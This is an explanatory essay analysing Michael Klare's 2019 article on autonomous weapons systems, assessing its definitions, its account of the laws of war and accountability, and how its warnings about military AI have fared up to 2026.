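# Michael Klare's "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War" (2019)

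## What is the article, and what does it argue?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots. The American security scholar Michael T. Klare surveyed them in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, an article published in March 2019 in *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association. Klare describes the weapons that the United States, Russia and China were then developing, and warns that competition among these countries will leave people with less and less control over what the weapons attack. He doubts that a machine could obey the rules of armed conflict, and he ends with the proposals diplomats were then considering, which ranged from a ban to a voluntary code.

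From 1985 to 2018, Klare held a professorship in peace and world security studies shared by five Massachusetts institutions, according to the author's note in his *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a later report for the association. His books include *Resource Wars* and *Blood and Oil*, and the Forum on the Arms Trade's profile, *Michael Klare*, lists him as defense correspondent of the American magazine *The Nation*. By 2019 he was professor emeritus at Hampshire College and a senior visiting fellow at the association, which hoped the fellowship would also make its material more useful to college teachers, according to its own profile, *Michael Klare*. The article suits such readers because Klare explains the technology and the law from scratch. He addresses his last paragraph to diplomats and policymakers.

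The article is the second in a six-part series, "Arms Control Tomorrow", which Klare wrote between December 2018 and December 2020. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, conceived the series. The first article introduces new military technologies in general, three others cover hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and automated command systems, and the last proposes a strategy for restraining them all. When Klare gathered the six into his 2023 report, he named "strategic stability" as their common concern, meaning the risk that new weapons might lead a government to use nuclear arms by accident or too early in a crisis. That concern helps explain why the article discusses submarines at length, although its title refers to the laws of war.

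The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customary rules that limit how states and armed groups fight and that protect people who are not fighting. They apply to all weapons, but some treaties also restrict particular ones. The most relevant here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which has 128 parties. The German political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), describes it as a framework whose restrictions are in separate protocols, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon. To add a protocol, the parties agree to negotiate, work out a text and adopt it by consensus, and each state then decides whether to accept it. The parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers this way in 1995.

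Consensus means that no party objects, so one government can stop a protocol or keep negotiations on it from starting. States that want stronger rules can make a separate treaty, as Canada and others did in 1997 after finding the CCW's rules on land mines too weak, but such a treaty does not bind the countries that stay out. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW parties, has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. Klare was writing two years into those talks.

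### A crewless ship and a definition

The article begins with *Sea Hunter*, a 132-foot trimaran with no permanent crew, which the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, christened in Portland, Oregon, in April 2016. DARPA designed it to roam the oceans for months, look for enemy submarines and report their positions to distant human operators. By early 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back with nobody aboard. Klare presents it as the start of a navy with fewer large warships and many cheap crewless ones. He quotes Fred Kennedy of DARPA, who wanted to replace the "king" and "queen" on the maritime chessboard with pawns, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who imagined "wolfpacks" of robotic submarine hunters.

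As Klare describes it, *Sea Hunter* finds submarines and people decide what to do about them, so it is not an autonomous weapon. He gets to autonomous weapons by forecasting that the Navy may deploy swarms of such ships, "some capable of attacking submarines on their own". He similarly treats the Army's robotic supply carrier, an unarmed vehicle meant to haul infantry equipment for up to 60 miles over 72 hours, as an early stage in a plan that the Army set out in 2017. That plan runs from tethered machines through remote control and semi-autonomous functions to full autonomy. It is good evidence of what the Army wanted, but weaker evidence of what the Army would field, or when.

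Klare then lists the four components an autonomous weapon needs: a mobile platform such as an aircraft, ship or ground vehicle; sensors that scan the surroundings; processors that classify what the sensors find; and algorithms that start an attack when an allowable target appears. He also gives the definition from the Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...".

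Klare's definition does not quite match the Pentagon's, which does not require the weapon to move about. He also leaves out the second sentence of the Pentagon's definition, an omission that matters for his examples. That sentence counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, even if a person is supervising and can override it.

Klare's choice of definition was still natural. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the Pentagon's 2012 directive the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to it. The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 with a new *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) but kept the definition, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023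 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### Three weapons on the spectrum

Klare treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He takes the idea from the US Congressional Research Service, which defines autonomy as the independence that people grant a system for a given task. A common shorthand, explained in an article at War on the Rocks, classifies machines by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for human input before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can step in.

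The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Its computer picks the target and opens fire, and a sailor can take over or stop it, so the human is on the loop. Klare does not count it as fully autonomous because operators are always present and the gun cannot "independently search for and strike enemy assets".

Both reasons are weaker than they look. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists search first among the functions that Phalanx performs autonomously, ahead of detection, tracking and firing. Klare presumably means that the gun cannot leave the ship to search for targets. The second sentence of the Pentagon's definition counts a weapon as autonomous even if operators supervise it. The Department of Defense also had a rule that allowed forces to use supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden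 or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select human beings as targets.

Klare had drawn the line differently a few months earlier. In his review of *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, he wrote that some fully autonomous weapons were already in service, such as Aegis, a ship-defence system with a mode in which it fires missiles automatically but operators can abort. It is hard to see why Aegis should count as fully autonomous if Phalanx does not. Sauer has a better reason for leaving Phalanx out. He calls it automatic because it repeats programmed actions against inanimate targets in a narrow and fairly controlled setting, though he concedes that the contrast with "autonomous" is artificial.

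A person chooses the target for most air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles. Klare does not count these missiles as autonomous because they cannot linger over an area and look for targets. He does not discuss who can stop them after launch, and there may be no one who can stop a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in by itself. The Pentagon still classed such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. Its categories depend on who selects the target rather than who can abort the attack, so a missile that no one can call back can count as semi-autonomous, while a gun that a sailor can switch off can count as autonomous.

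The third example is Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead and destroys air-defence radars. Its operators choose the area and launch it. The drone then circles, for several hours if necessary, until it detects an enemy radar and attacks, without a person picking the individual radar. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is, and the brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI lists no means of calling off the attack, although its brochure for a related drone, *HAROP* (2025), advertises remote human supervision and an abort function. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, most loitering munitions (weapons that circle before they strike) are promised to have an operator who authorises each attack.

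Klare counts Harpy as one of the few weapons in service with the full set of abilities. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article at the law and policy site Just Security, similarly describes Harpy as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition since the early 1990s. That date fits poorly with Klare's account of steady advance, because it makes his clearest example of an autonomous weapon an old one. Harpy also looks for radar emissions, a far simpler task than telling a soldier from a farmer. In the 2023 version of the article, Klare cites the drone as proof that aircraft are "increasingly" gaining such abilities, but a weapon that old cannot show this.

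### From rivalry to the law

Klare gives two reasons why armed forces want more autonomy in their weapons. The first is that the services see practical benefits. Robotic vessels are cheap enough that the Navy might buy hundreds for the price of a destroyer, and the Army would like to send machines to the most exposed positions. The second is fear of rivals. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report that Klare quotes, it is "possible if not likely" that the United States would feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if its enemies did. Klare warns that this fear may lead governments to field weapons before they know what the weapons will do.

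Klare argues that no amount of training can prepare an algorithm for everything that happens in battle, and he cites an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. Enemies could also deceive or hack such systems. Meanwhile the human role is shrinking, and he describes two ways it could vanish. Commanders might send a drone to attack anyone who fits a description, such as "adult male armed with gun", or let drones fire at their own discretion whenever the radio link fails. In both cases, a person would launch the drone without anyone ordering the particular killing.

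US policy on lost radio links was stricter than a reader of the article would guess. Under a 2012 Department of Defense directive, semi-autonomous weapons on crewless craft that lost contact with their operators could attack only targets an operator had already selected. An armed drone that broke this rule would count as an autonomous weapon and would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Klare's scenario was still possible, because the directive banned nothing outright. He quotes its general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which many people have read as a promise to keep a human in every decision to fire. A colonel working on defences against drones read it that way in 2021. CSIS, a Washington think tank, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*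 that he was "simply wrong".

Klare's legal questions also start from the absence of a human order to kill. He asks who is responsible for a crime if a machine chose the victim. He also asks whether a machine could respect distinction, the duty to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. His test cases are a pickup truck with a gun hidden under a tarpaulin and a sniper in an apartment block full of residents. He then returns to strategy and warns that drone swarms hunting for missile submarines might push Russia or China to launch first.

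Klare identifies three approaches to controlling autonomous weapons. The first is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that would ban fully autonomous weapons. The second, proposed by France and Germany, is a political declaration (a public commitment without legal force) and a code of conduct. The third appeals to ethics and to the Martens clause, an 1899 treaty provision that invokes the principles of humanity where no specific rule applies. Its supporters want a ban, so it is more an argument for the first approach than a separate plan. Klare asks governments to act before the weapons spread and to "weigh the advantages of a total ban and consider other measures", but he does not choose among the three approaches.

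### Sources and judgements

The article is a survey. Of its fourteen endnotes, three cite US military documents, three cite Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports and two cite Scharre's book. Klare quotes only one argument that machines cannot make the judgements the law demands, and it comes from Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban. No note cites a court, a military law manual or the Geneva Conventions, and Klare relies on the CRS for the meaning of distinction and proportionality. One of the article's five headed sections covers the law, along with ethics and nuclear deterrence. That section refers to a "Hague Convention of 1898", which Klare corrected to 1899 in the later version.

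Klare mostly reports what each side believes about the ban and about whether better software could satisfy the law. He gives his own opinion more freely elsewhere. He calls accidents in war "almost inevitable", says the trend of technology leads "eventually to a time when humans are uninvolved entirely", and thinks it "unlikely" that a robot could spot the disguised pickup truck. These are reasonable guesses, but he cites no tests of military systems to support them. The article also presents only two sides, advocates and critics, and leaves out a middle position that Klare had described in his 2018 review. There he reported Scharre's view that engineers could in theory build machines able to comply with the law, and that the remaining risk of misjudgement was a reason to keep humans supervising them.

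The 2023 version has a new opening, about a naval exercise off San Diego in April 2021, and new tables of weapons. The table headed "Major U.S. Autonomous Weapons Systems" includes the MQ-9 Reaper, an attack drone that a human pilot flies by remote control, according to the same table.

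## Can an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war?

Klare's legal doubts about autonomous weapons concern distinction, proportionality and responsibility. He also reports an argument that the Martens clause forbids these weapons however capable they are. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the protections of the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but most of its rules on attacks still bind American forces as customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, make this point in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a long legal defence of autonomous weapons.

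### The rules and Klare's wording

Article 48 of the Protocol states the duty of distinction, which applies at all times. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Article 50 requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

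Klare writes that distinction means discriminating between combatants and civilians and sparing civilians "to the greatest extent possible". The second half of this definition is too weak, because an attacker may never aim at civilians, even though an attacker may sometimes strike a target while foreseeing that civilians nearby will die.

Klare's definition of proportionality is less accurate. He says that armed forces must use "no more force than needed to achieve the intended objective" and avoid unnecessary collateral damage. That is closer to military necessity, the principle that permits only the force a legitimate military purpose requires. Under Article 51, the test is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An army could use the smallest bomb that would achieve its objective and still break this rule,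 if the objective didn't justify the expected civilian deaths. The error weakens Klare's own case, because finding the least force that will work is the kind of problem computers handle well, whereas the law has no accepted definition of "excessive".

Klare leaves out the rules on precautions in attack. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This omission matters more than any of his misquotations. The duty to call off an attack supports his worries, because once a weapon is out of contact, nobody else can notice that a bus has stopped beside the target. But his opponents could cite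 the duty to choose the least harmful weapon, since that might sometimes be an autonomous one.

He also omits weapons reviews. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. These reviews seem to offer only a limited test of Klare's doubts because, as Schmitt and Thurnher explain, reviewers consider only the weapon's normal, intended use. Reviewers generally leave proportionality and precautions aside because both depend on the particular attack. Article 36 also does not require the state to publish its findings. Schmitt and Thurnher think a significant modification calls for a new review, but it is hard to say when a weapon whose software keeps learning has changed enough to need one. The status of reviews was still in dispute in January 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation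 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording that treated them as additional to states' legal obligations.

### A thousand pickup trucks

Klare's best example is the armed pickup under a tarpaulin, which he thinks a hardened veteran might still recognise. An example with invented numbers shows how hard the task is for a person or a machine. Suppose 1,000 pickups use a road and 20 of them are armed. A classifier (software that sorts what its sensors detect) is right 95% of the time, for armed and unarmed trucks alike. A human observer is right 90% of the time.

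| | Armed trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Civilian share of flagged trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 95% right | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 72% |
| Human, 90% right | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 84% |

The classifier makes half as many mistakes as the human, yet most of the trucks it flags are civilian. Civilian trucks outnumber armed ones by 49 to one, so even a small error rate can flag more civilian trucks than there are armed ones. For only one in 20 flagged trucks to be civilian, the classifier could misjudge just one of the 980 civilian trucks, an error rate of about 0.1%. If half of the 1,000 trucks were armed, the original classifier would already meet that standard, flagging 475 armed trucks and 25 civilian ones. An accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging whether a weapon is lawful unless we also know where it will operate.

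Neither figure settles much, whether a critic cites the 72% against machines or a supporter cites the 84% against people, because flagging a truck is not the same as firing at it. A reasonable attacker would hesitate when a truck is more likely than not to be civilian, which is roughly where Schmitt and Thurnher place the legal threshold for doubt. Neither the soldier nor the machine could therefore lawfully attack a truck just because it was flagged.

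The comparison then depends on what the soldier and the machine can each do next. A soldier might follow the truck or ask another unit about it. A machine can scan the truck again, but it would probably repeat its errors, since a tarpaulin that causes a misclassification once is likely to cause it again. If the second set of errors were independent of the first, the civilian share of the trucks flagged twice would fall to about 12%.

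*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) offers a way round the problem. Where fighters look like civilians, soldiers must often hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act, and a machine could follow the same rule by recognising a weapon pointed at somebody. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a machine can wait until the enemy shoots at it, because it has no life to protect. With Klare's trucks, the machine would hold its fire until the crew uncovered the gun.

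That rule seems workable when someone is using a gun. It helps less with a lookout or someone who directs mortar fire by mobile phone, and the 2025 article accepts that a cautious program would have to treat such people as civilians. An army that adopted the rule would give up some targets that its soldiers could lawfully attack.

### Snipers in an occupied tenement

Klare's example of a sniper in an occupied building is a test of proportionality. Part of assessing proportionality is estimating civilian casualties, which US forces already do from a weapon's precision and blast, the building's construction and the number of people likely to be inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why software could not do the same.

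The other part is a judgement of value. Suppose a missile would kill the sniper and four residents. If the sniper is only delaying a patrol that could take another street, four deaths look excessive. If he is about to stop the evacuation of a hundred wounded people, a reasonable commander might accept them. The building, the missile and the estimated deaths are the same in both cases. No sensor on the weapon can detect the difference, because it depends on what else is happening and what the commander is trying to achieve.

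Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in 2018 that a machine could not make this judgement. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The two groups argued that reasonableness includes ethics and that no programmer could prepare a weapon for every situation. Schmitt and Thurnher concede much of this, and think it unlikely that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage well by themselves.

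Their solution is for people to make the judgement in advance. A programmer could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, such as one civilian for an enemy tank during intense fighting. The commander could adjust the limit before launch, or decide not to use the weapon if the limit did not suit the situation. A tank is a favourable example because its military value is fairly stable. The value of killing a particular sniper can change within minutes, so a limit fixed in advance would have to be very low. The weapon might then comply with the law only by almost never firing at an occupied building, which would do little to help the patrol.

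### Does the law judge the weapon or the attack?

These replies rest on a general argument that critics confuse unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. A rifle is lawful, although a soldier can murder a prisoner with it. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, if nobody can aim it at a lawful target, or if nobody can control its effects. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to use against targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an army could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert with a weapon that cannot recognise civilians.

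Such a weapon would have to stay in the permitted area, and it would arguably need a time limit too, since few places stay empty of civilians for long. Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from fighters. Their argument is therefore less permissive than their opposition to a ban suggests.

Supporters of autonomous weapons insist that the law should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots over Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters and shot them down, despite flying close enough to see them. These cases prove that human supervision can fail, but they are weaker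 evidence that an autonomous weapon would have done better. The computers on the *Vincennes* only had to measure the airliner's course, while the crew had to decide what it meant.

The 2025 article goes further, claiming that the duty of precaution can oblige an army to use an autonomous weapon. Its example is an enemy command post in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians. The civilians would die because the drone mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb would otherwise be lawful, the less deadly drone must be lawful too, and choosing the bomb would be illegal.

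One objection is that the bomb's civilian victims die because they are near a target, whereas the drone selects its victims. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. On this view, the attacker is the person who launches the drone, and that person aims at the command post. This answer works for a single building that is itself a military objective, but less well for a drone searching a whole district, because the person launching it may not be aiming at any single objective. Article 51 already forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

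The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. In June 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use. An ICRC working paper in August added that they should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. A converted pickup is probably a military objective because of its use rather than its nature, so this rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking Klare's trucks.

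These positions are closer than the dispute over a ban suggests, since Schmitt and Thurnher also rely on limits of place and time. They would leave each commander to work out those limits under existing law, while the ICRC wants states to write them down beforehand. Much depends on how well a commander can predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC says users probably will not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. If so, the people planning an attack have little basis for the judgements that Article 57 requires. Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that launching a weapon in such ignorance is already unreasonable and therefore unlawful, but a treaty would still give commanders a clearer rule than a standard of reasonableness.

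Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature in 2013 and wrote that no autonomous weapon had left the drawing board, overlooking Israel's Harpy. In a 2026 paper, the German research institute GIGA contends that autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas, and so breach Articles 48 and 51. Schmitt and Thurnher would attribute the breach to the decision to deploy the weapons there, not to the weapons themselves. But if GIGA is right about how the weapons perform, the same attacks would also be unlawful by Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning.

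### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Existing law often answers Klare's question about responsibility as it applies to commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher write that commanders are criminally responsible for an indiscriminate attack if they order a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix. Superiors are also liable if they knew such an attack was coming and failed to stop it, or learned of it afterwards and did nothing to hold those responsible to account.

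An operator who knowingly launches the weapon in such a place commits the same crime, but proving what the operator knew may be harder. Courts judge people in war on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an operator may not know how a classifier reacts to tarpaulins. This is a partial excuse at best, because using a weapon without understanding its limits may itself be reckless.

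The developer is less directly connected to the crime. Schmitt and Thurnher call it "spurious" to hold designers accountable for war crimes unless they specifically designed the system to commit them. By that standard, a programmer who overlooked a flaw years before the war would not be liable for war crimes.

The state can still be held to account under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, but a violation must be established, and compensation does not punish anyone.

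This leaves the case where everyone took reasonable care but the weapon killed civilians in a way nobody foresaw. Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap. The accountability that Schmitt and Thurnher promise for "recklessness or criminal misuse" does not cover it. The gap is not unique to autonomous weapons, since a missile that loses its guidance can also kill civilians without anyone being guilty. Klare is right that the gap exists, but it should shrink with experience, because after a weapon has mistaken several farmers for fighters, its next commander can hardly call the same mistake unforeseeable.

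Agreement on the principle has not ended the dispute over accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed language in the Geneva draft under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but that language does not identify which person is responsible. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) opened a series on the subject at West Point in March, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still listed accountability among the objections in September.

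### Can the Martens clause ban a weapon by itself?

Where no treaty applies, the 1977 wording of the Martens clause protects people through principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Klare quotes the last phrase as "human conscience". This slip affects the argument, unlike his wrong date for the Hague Convention. "Human conscience" suggests a moral sense that people have and machines lack, whereas lawyers applying the actual wording would look for evidence of what the public and governments believe.

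Human Rights Watch relies on both ideas. On humanity, it argues that a machine cannot feel compassion or understand what a death means, so it would reduce people to objects even if it hit only lawful targets. Better software would not remove this objection. A defender could reply that an artillery shell doesn't understand what a death means either, and that the person who fires it has to. Schmitt and Thurnher also point out that human emotions contributed to atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans.

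The evidence about public conscience is mixed. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of Americans, and 73% of those on active military duty, opposed the trend towards fully autonomous weapons. It admits that poll answers depend partly on the questions. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban, and more than 100 wanted some kind of binding instrument. This is better evidence that states want rules than that they all believe the weapons are already illegal.

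Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause applies. Schmitt and Thurnher call it a failsafe for gaps in the treaties and argue that very few gaps remain. They call the chance that a weapon could satisfy every other rule and fail only this one "exceptionally low". Human Rights Watch replies that existing treaties cover autonomous weapons only in general terms. Even if the clause applies, experts disagree about what it does. Some treat it as a reminder that customary law still applies, and the jurist Antonio Cassese treated it as a guide to interpreting doubtful rules. Others maintain that it is an independent source of law, and it could make a weapon illegal by itself only if they are right.

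Past practice gives that last reading little support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as an effective answer to rapid changes in military technology, yet it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. Opponents of blinding lasers appealed to humanity and conscience in the 1990s, but they won because states adopted a protocol.

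Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who teaches at Harvard, also calls for new law. In *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, Docherty (2018) describes the clause as a legal duty to consider moral implications and concludes that it reveals a gap that a new treaty should fill. Her claim is more defensible than the one Klare reports, and it leaves the decision with governments. The Geneva experts finished their work in 2026, and according to a post at the Lieber Institute, their final report did little more than restate existing law.

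## Have its warnings about military risk held up?

Klare also warned of four military risks. He feared that rivals would field autonomous weapons before understanding them, and that people would lose their part in decisions to kill. He also thought that enemies could fool the software, and that swarms of drones hunting nuclear missiles might provoke a nuclear launch. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have since provided some evidence on the first three risks, but the case for the fourth still rests mostly on reasoning.

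### Is the race outrunning the testing?

Klare's first warning is right only if countries are fielding autonomous weapons whose limits they have not worked out. Higher spending on autonomous weapons is not enough to prove it.

The spending is well documented. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to offset China's larger forces with thousands of crewless craft by August 2025. It apparently delivered only hundreds by then, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* (2025). Its replacement, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion, 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets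 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Klare's own examples have held up less well. *Sea Hunter* was still an experimental ship when it joined the Rim of the Pacific naval exercise in 2022. The Army bought several hundred unarmed supply carriers, but in 2025 it cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle that Klare expected to follow them. Small, cheap flying drones spread instead, and his article hardly considers them. Ukraine now has about 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands a month.

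China's progress is harder to judge. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The researchers concluded that the army was building prototypes of software to pilot crewless combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets. China has also worked on Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to carry 100 smaller autonomous ones. These projects are good evidence of ambition, but they don't establish that China has put such weapons into service.

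Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason for autonomy that has little to do with keeping up with a rival's programme. Most drones need a constant radio link to a pilot, and they crash or drift away when it is jammed. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine.

CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems. Early in its paper, it states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and that the United States cannot match Russia's rate of learning "by deliberating". Klare worried about this kind of reasoning, which uses a rival's lead to argue for speed even though the evidence for the lead is uncertain.

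American policy has moved in the same direction, though not steadily. In March 2019, the month Klare's article appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review required by the 2012 directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). After the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, an official said the review process had started but the details were classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well the Pentagon understands these weapons when it approves them.

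In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a Pentagon memo that month "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treats the requirement as part of Directive 3000.09. Liang's reading seems safer, since the White House ordered a rewrite of that directive in June. The 90-day deadline for the rewrite fell in early September, and it is unclear what the new text will require.

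Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed with the Pentagon in February when it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. According to Hiebert, Anthropic objected to such weapons while its models could not ensure that the weapons would avoid hitting civilians or friendly soldiers. On February 27 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon quickly made a deal with OpenAI, a competitor. An OpenAI official said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them out of the weapons themselves.

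Like Klare's first warning, Anthropic's objection concerned whether the technology was ready. But the dispute was over what a contract would permit, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon had a weapon ready for the software.

The testing budget is better evidence of haste. The Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, Liang reports. A Senate committee's draft law would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth in June about the risk to American troops if a rushed directive shortened testing. Klare was right that a race was coming, and these plans make his fear about testing more credible. But secrecy makes it hard to show that the United States has already fielded a weapon it does not understand.

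### Who chooses the target?

Klare's second warning was that the human role would shrink until it disappeared. To assess this, we need to distinguish software that suggests targets to people from weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

The first kind is in wide use. In March 2026 the Pentagon made a permanent programme of the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and choose targets. The *Wall Street Journal* and Axios reported that American forces used Claude within Maven to plan strikes on Iran, hours after Hegseth blacklisted Claude's maker, Anthropic. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) nonetheless describes human judgment as central to targeting in that war.

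A person can have the final say over a strike and still contribute little to the decision. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army's Lavender software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army replied that analysts examine each target independently. Lavender does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the attack. But if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender supports Klare's warning better than many weapons that meet the definition.

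The Pentagon may be moving towards a similar arrangement. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's business blog that relies on a Bloomberg report, a doctrine approved in April 2026 has commanders supervise strikes that AI initiates. They might have only seconds to veto a strike. The doctrine is unpublished, so this second-hand account warrants caution.

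Weapons that attack unaided are less common. The clearest example is still Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radars. In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases. People chose the targets, but Project Ploughshares explains that once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack even if jamming cut its link. Klare had imagined drones with much more autonomy, which would fire "at their discretion" after losing contact.

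Claims that drones have selected human victims on their own are harder to confirm. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya and were programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that any drone had picked a victim by itself. It is also uncertain whether Russia's V2U drone has done so, because a drone's capabilities don't prove how its crew used it.

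In November 2026 the Associated Press reported activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few places, but not widely. The story, carried by ABC as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), does not identify the places or the weapons.

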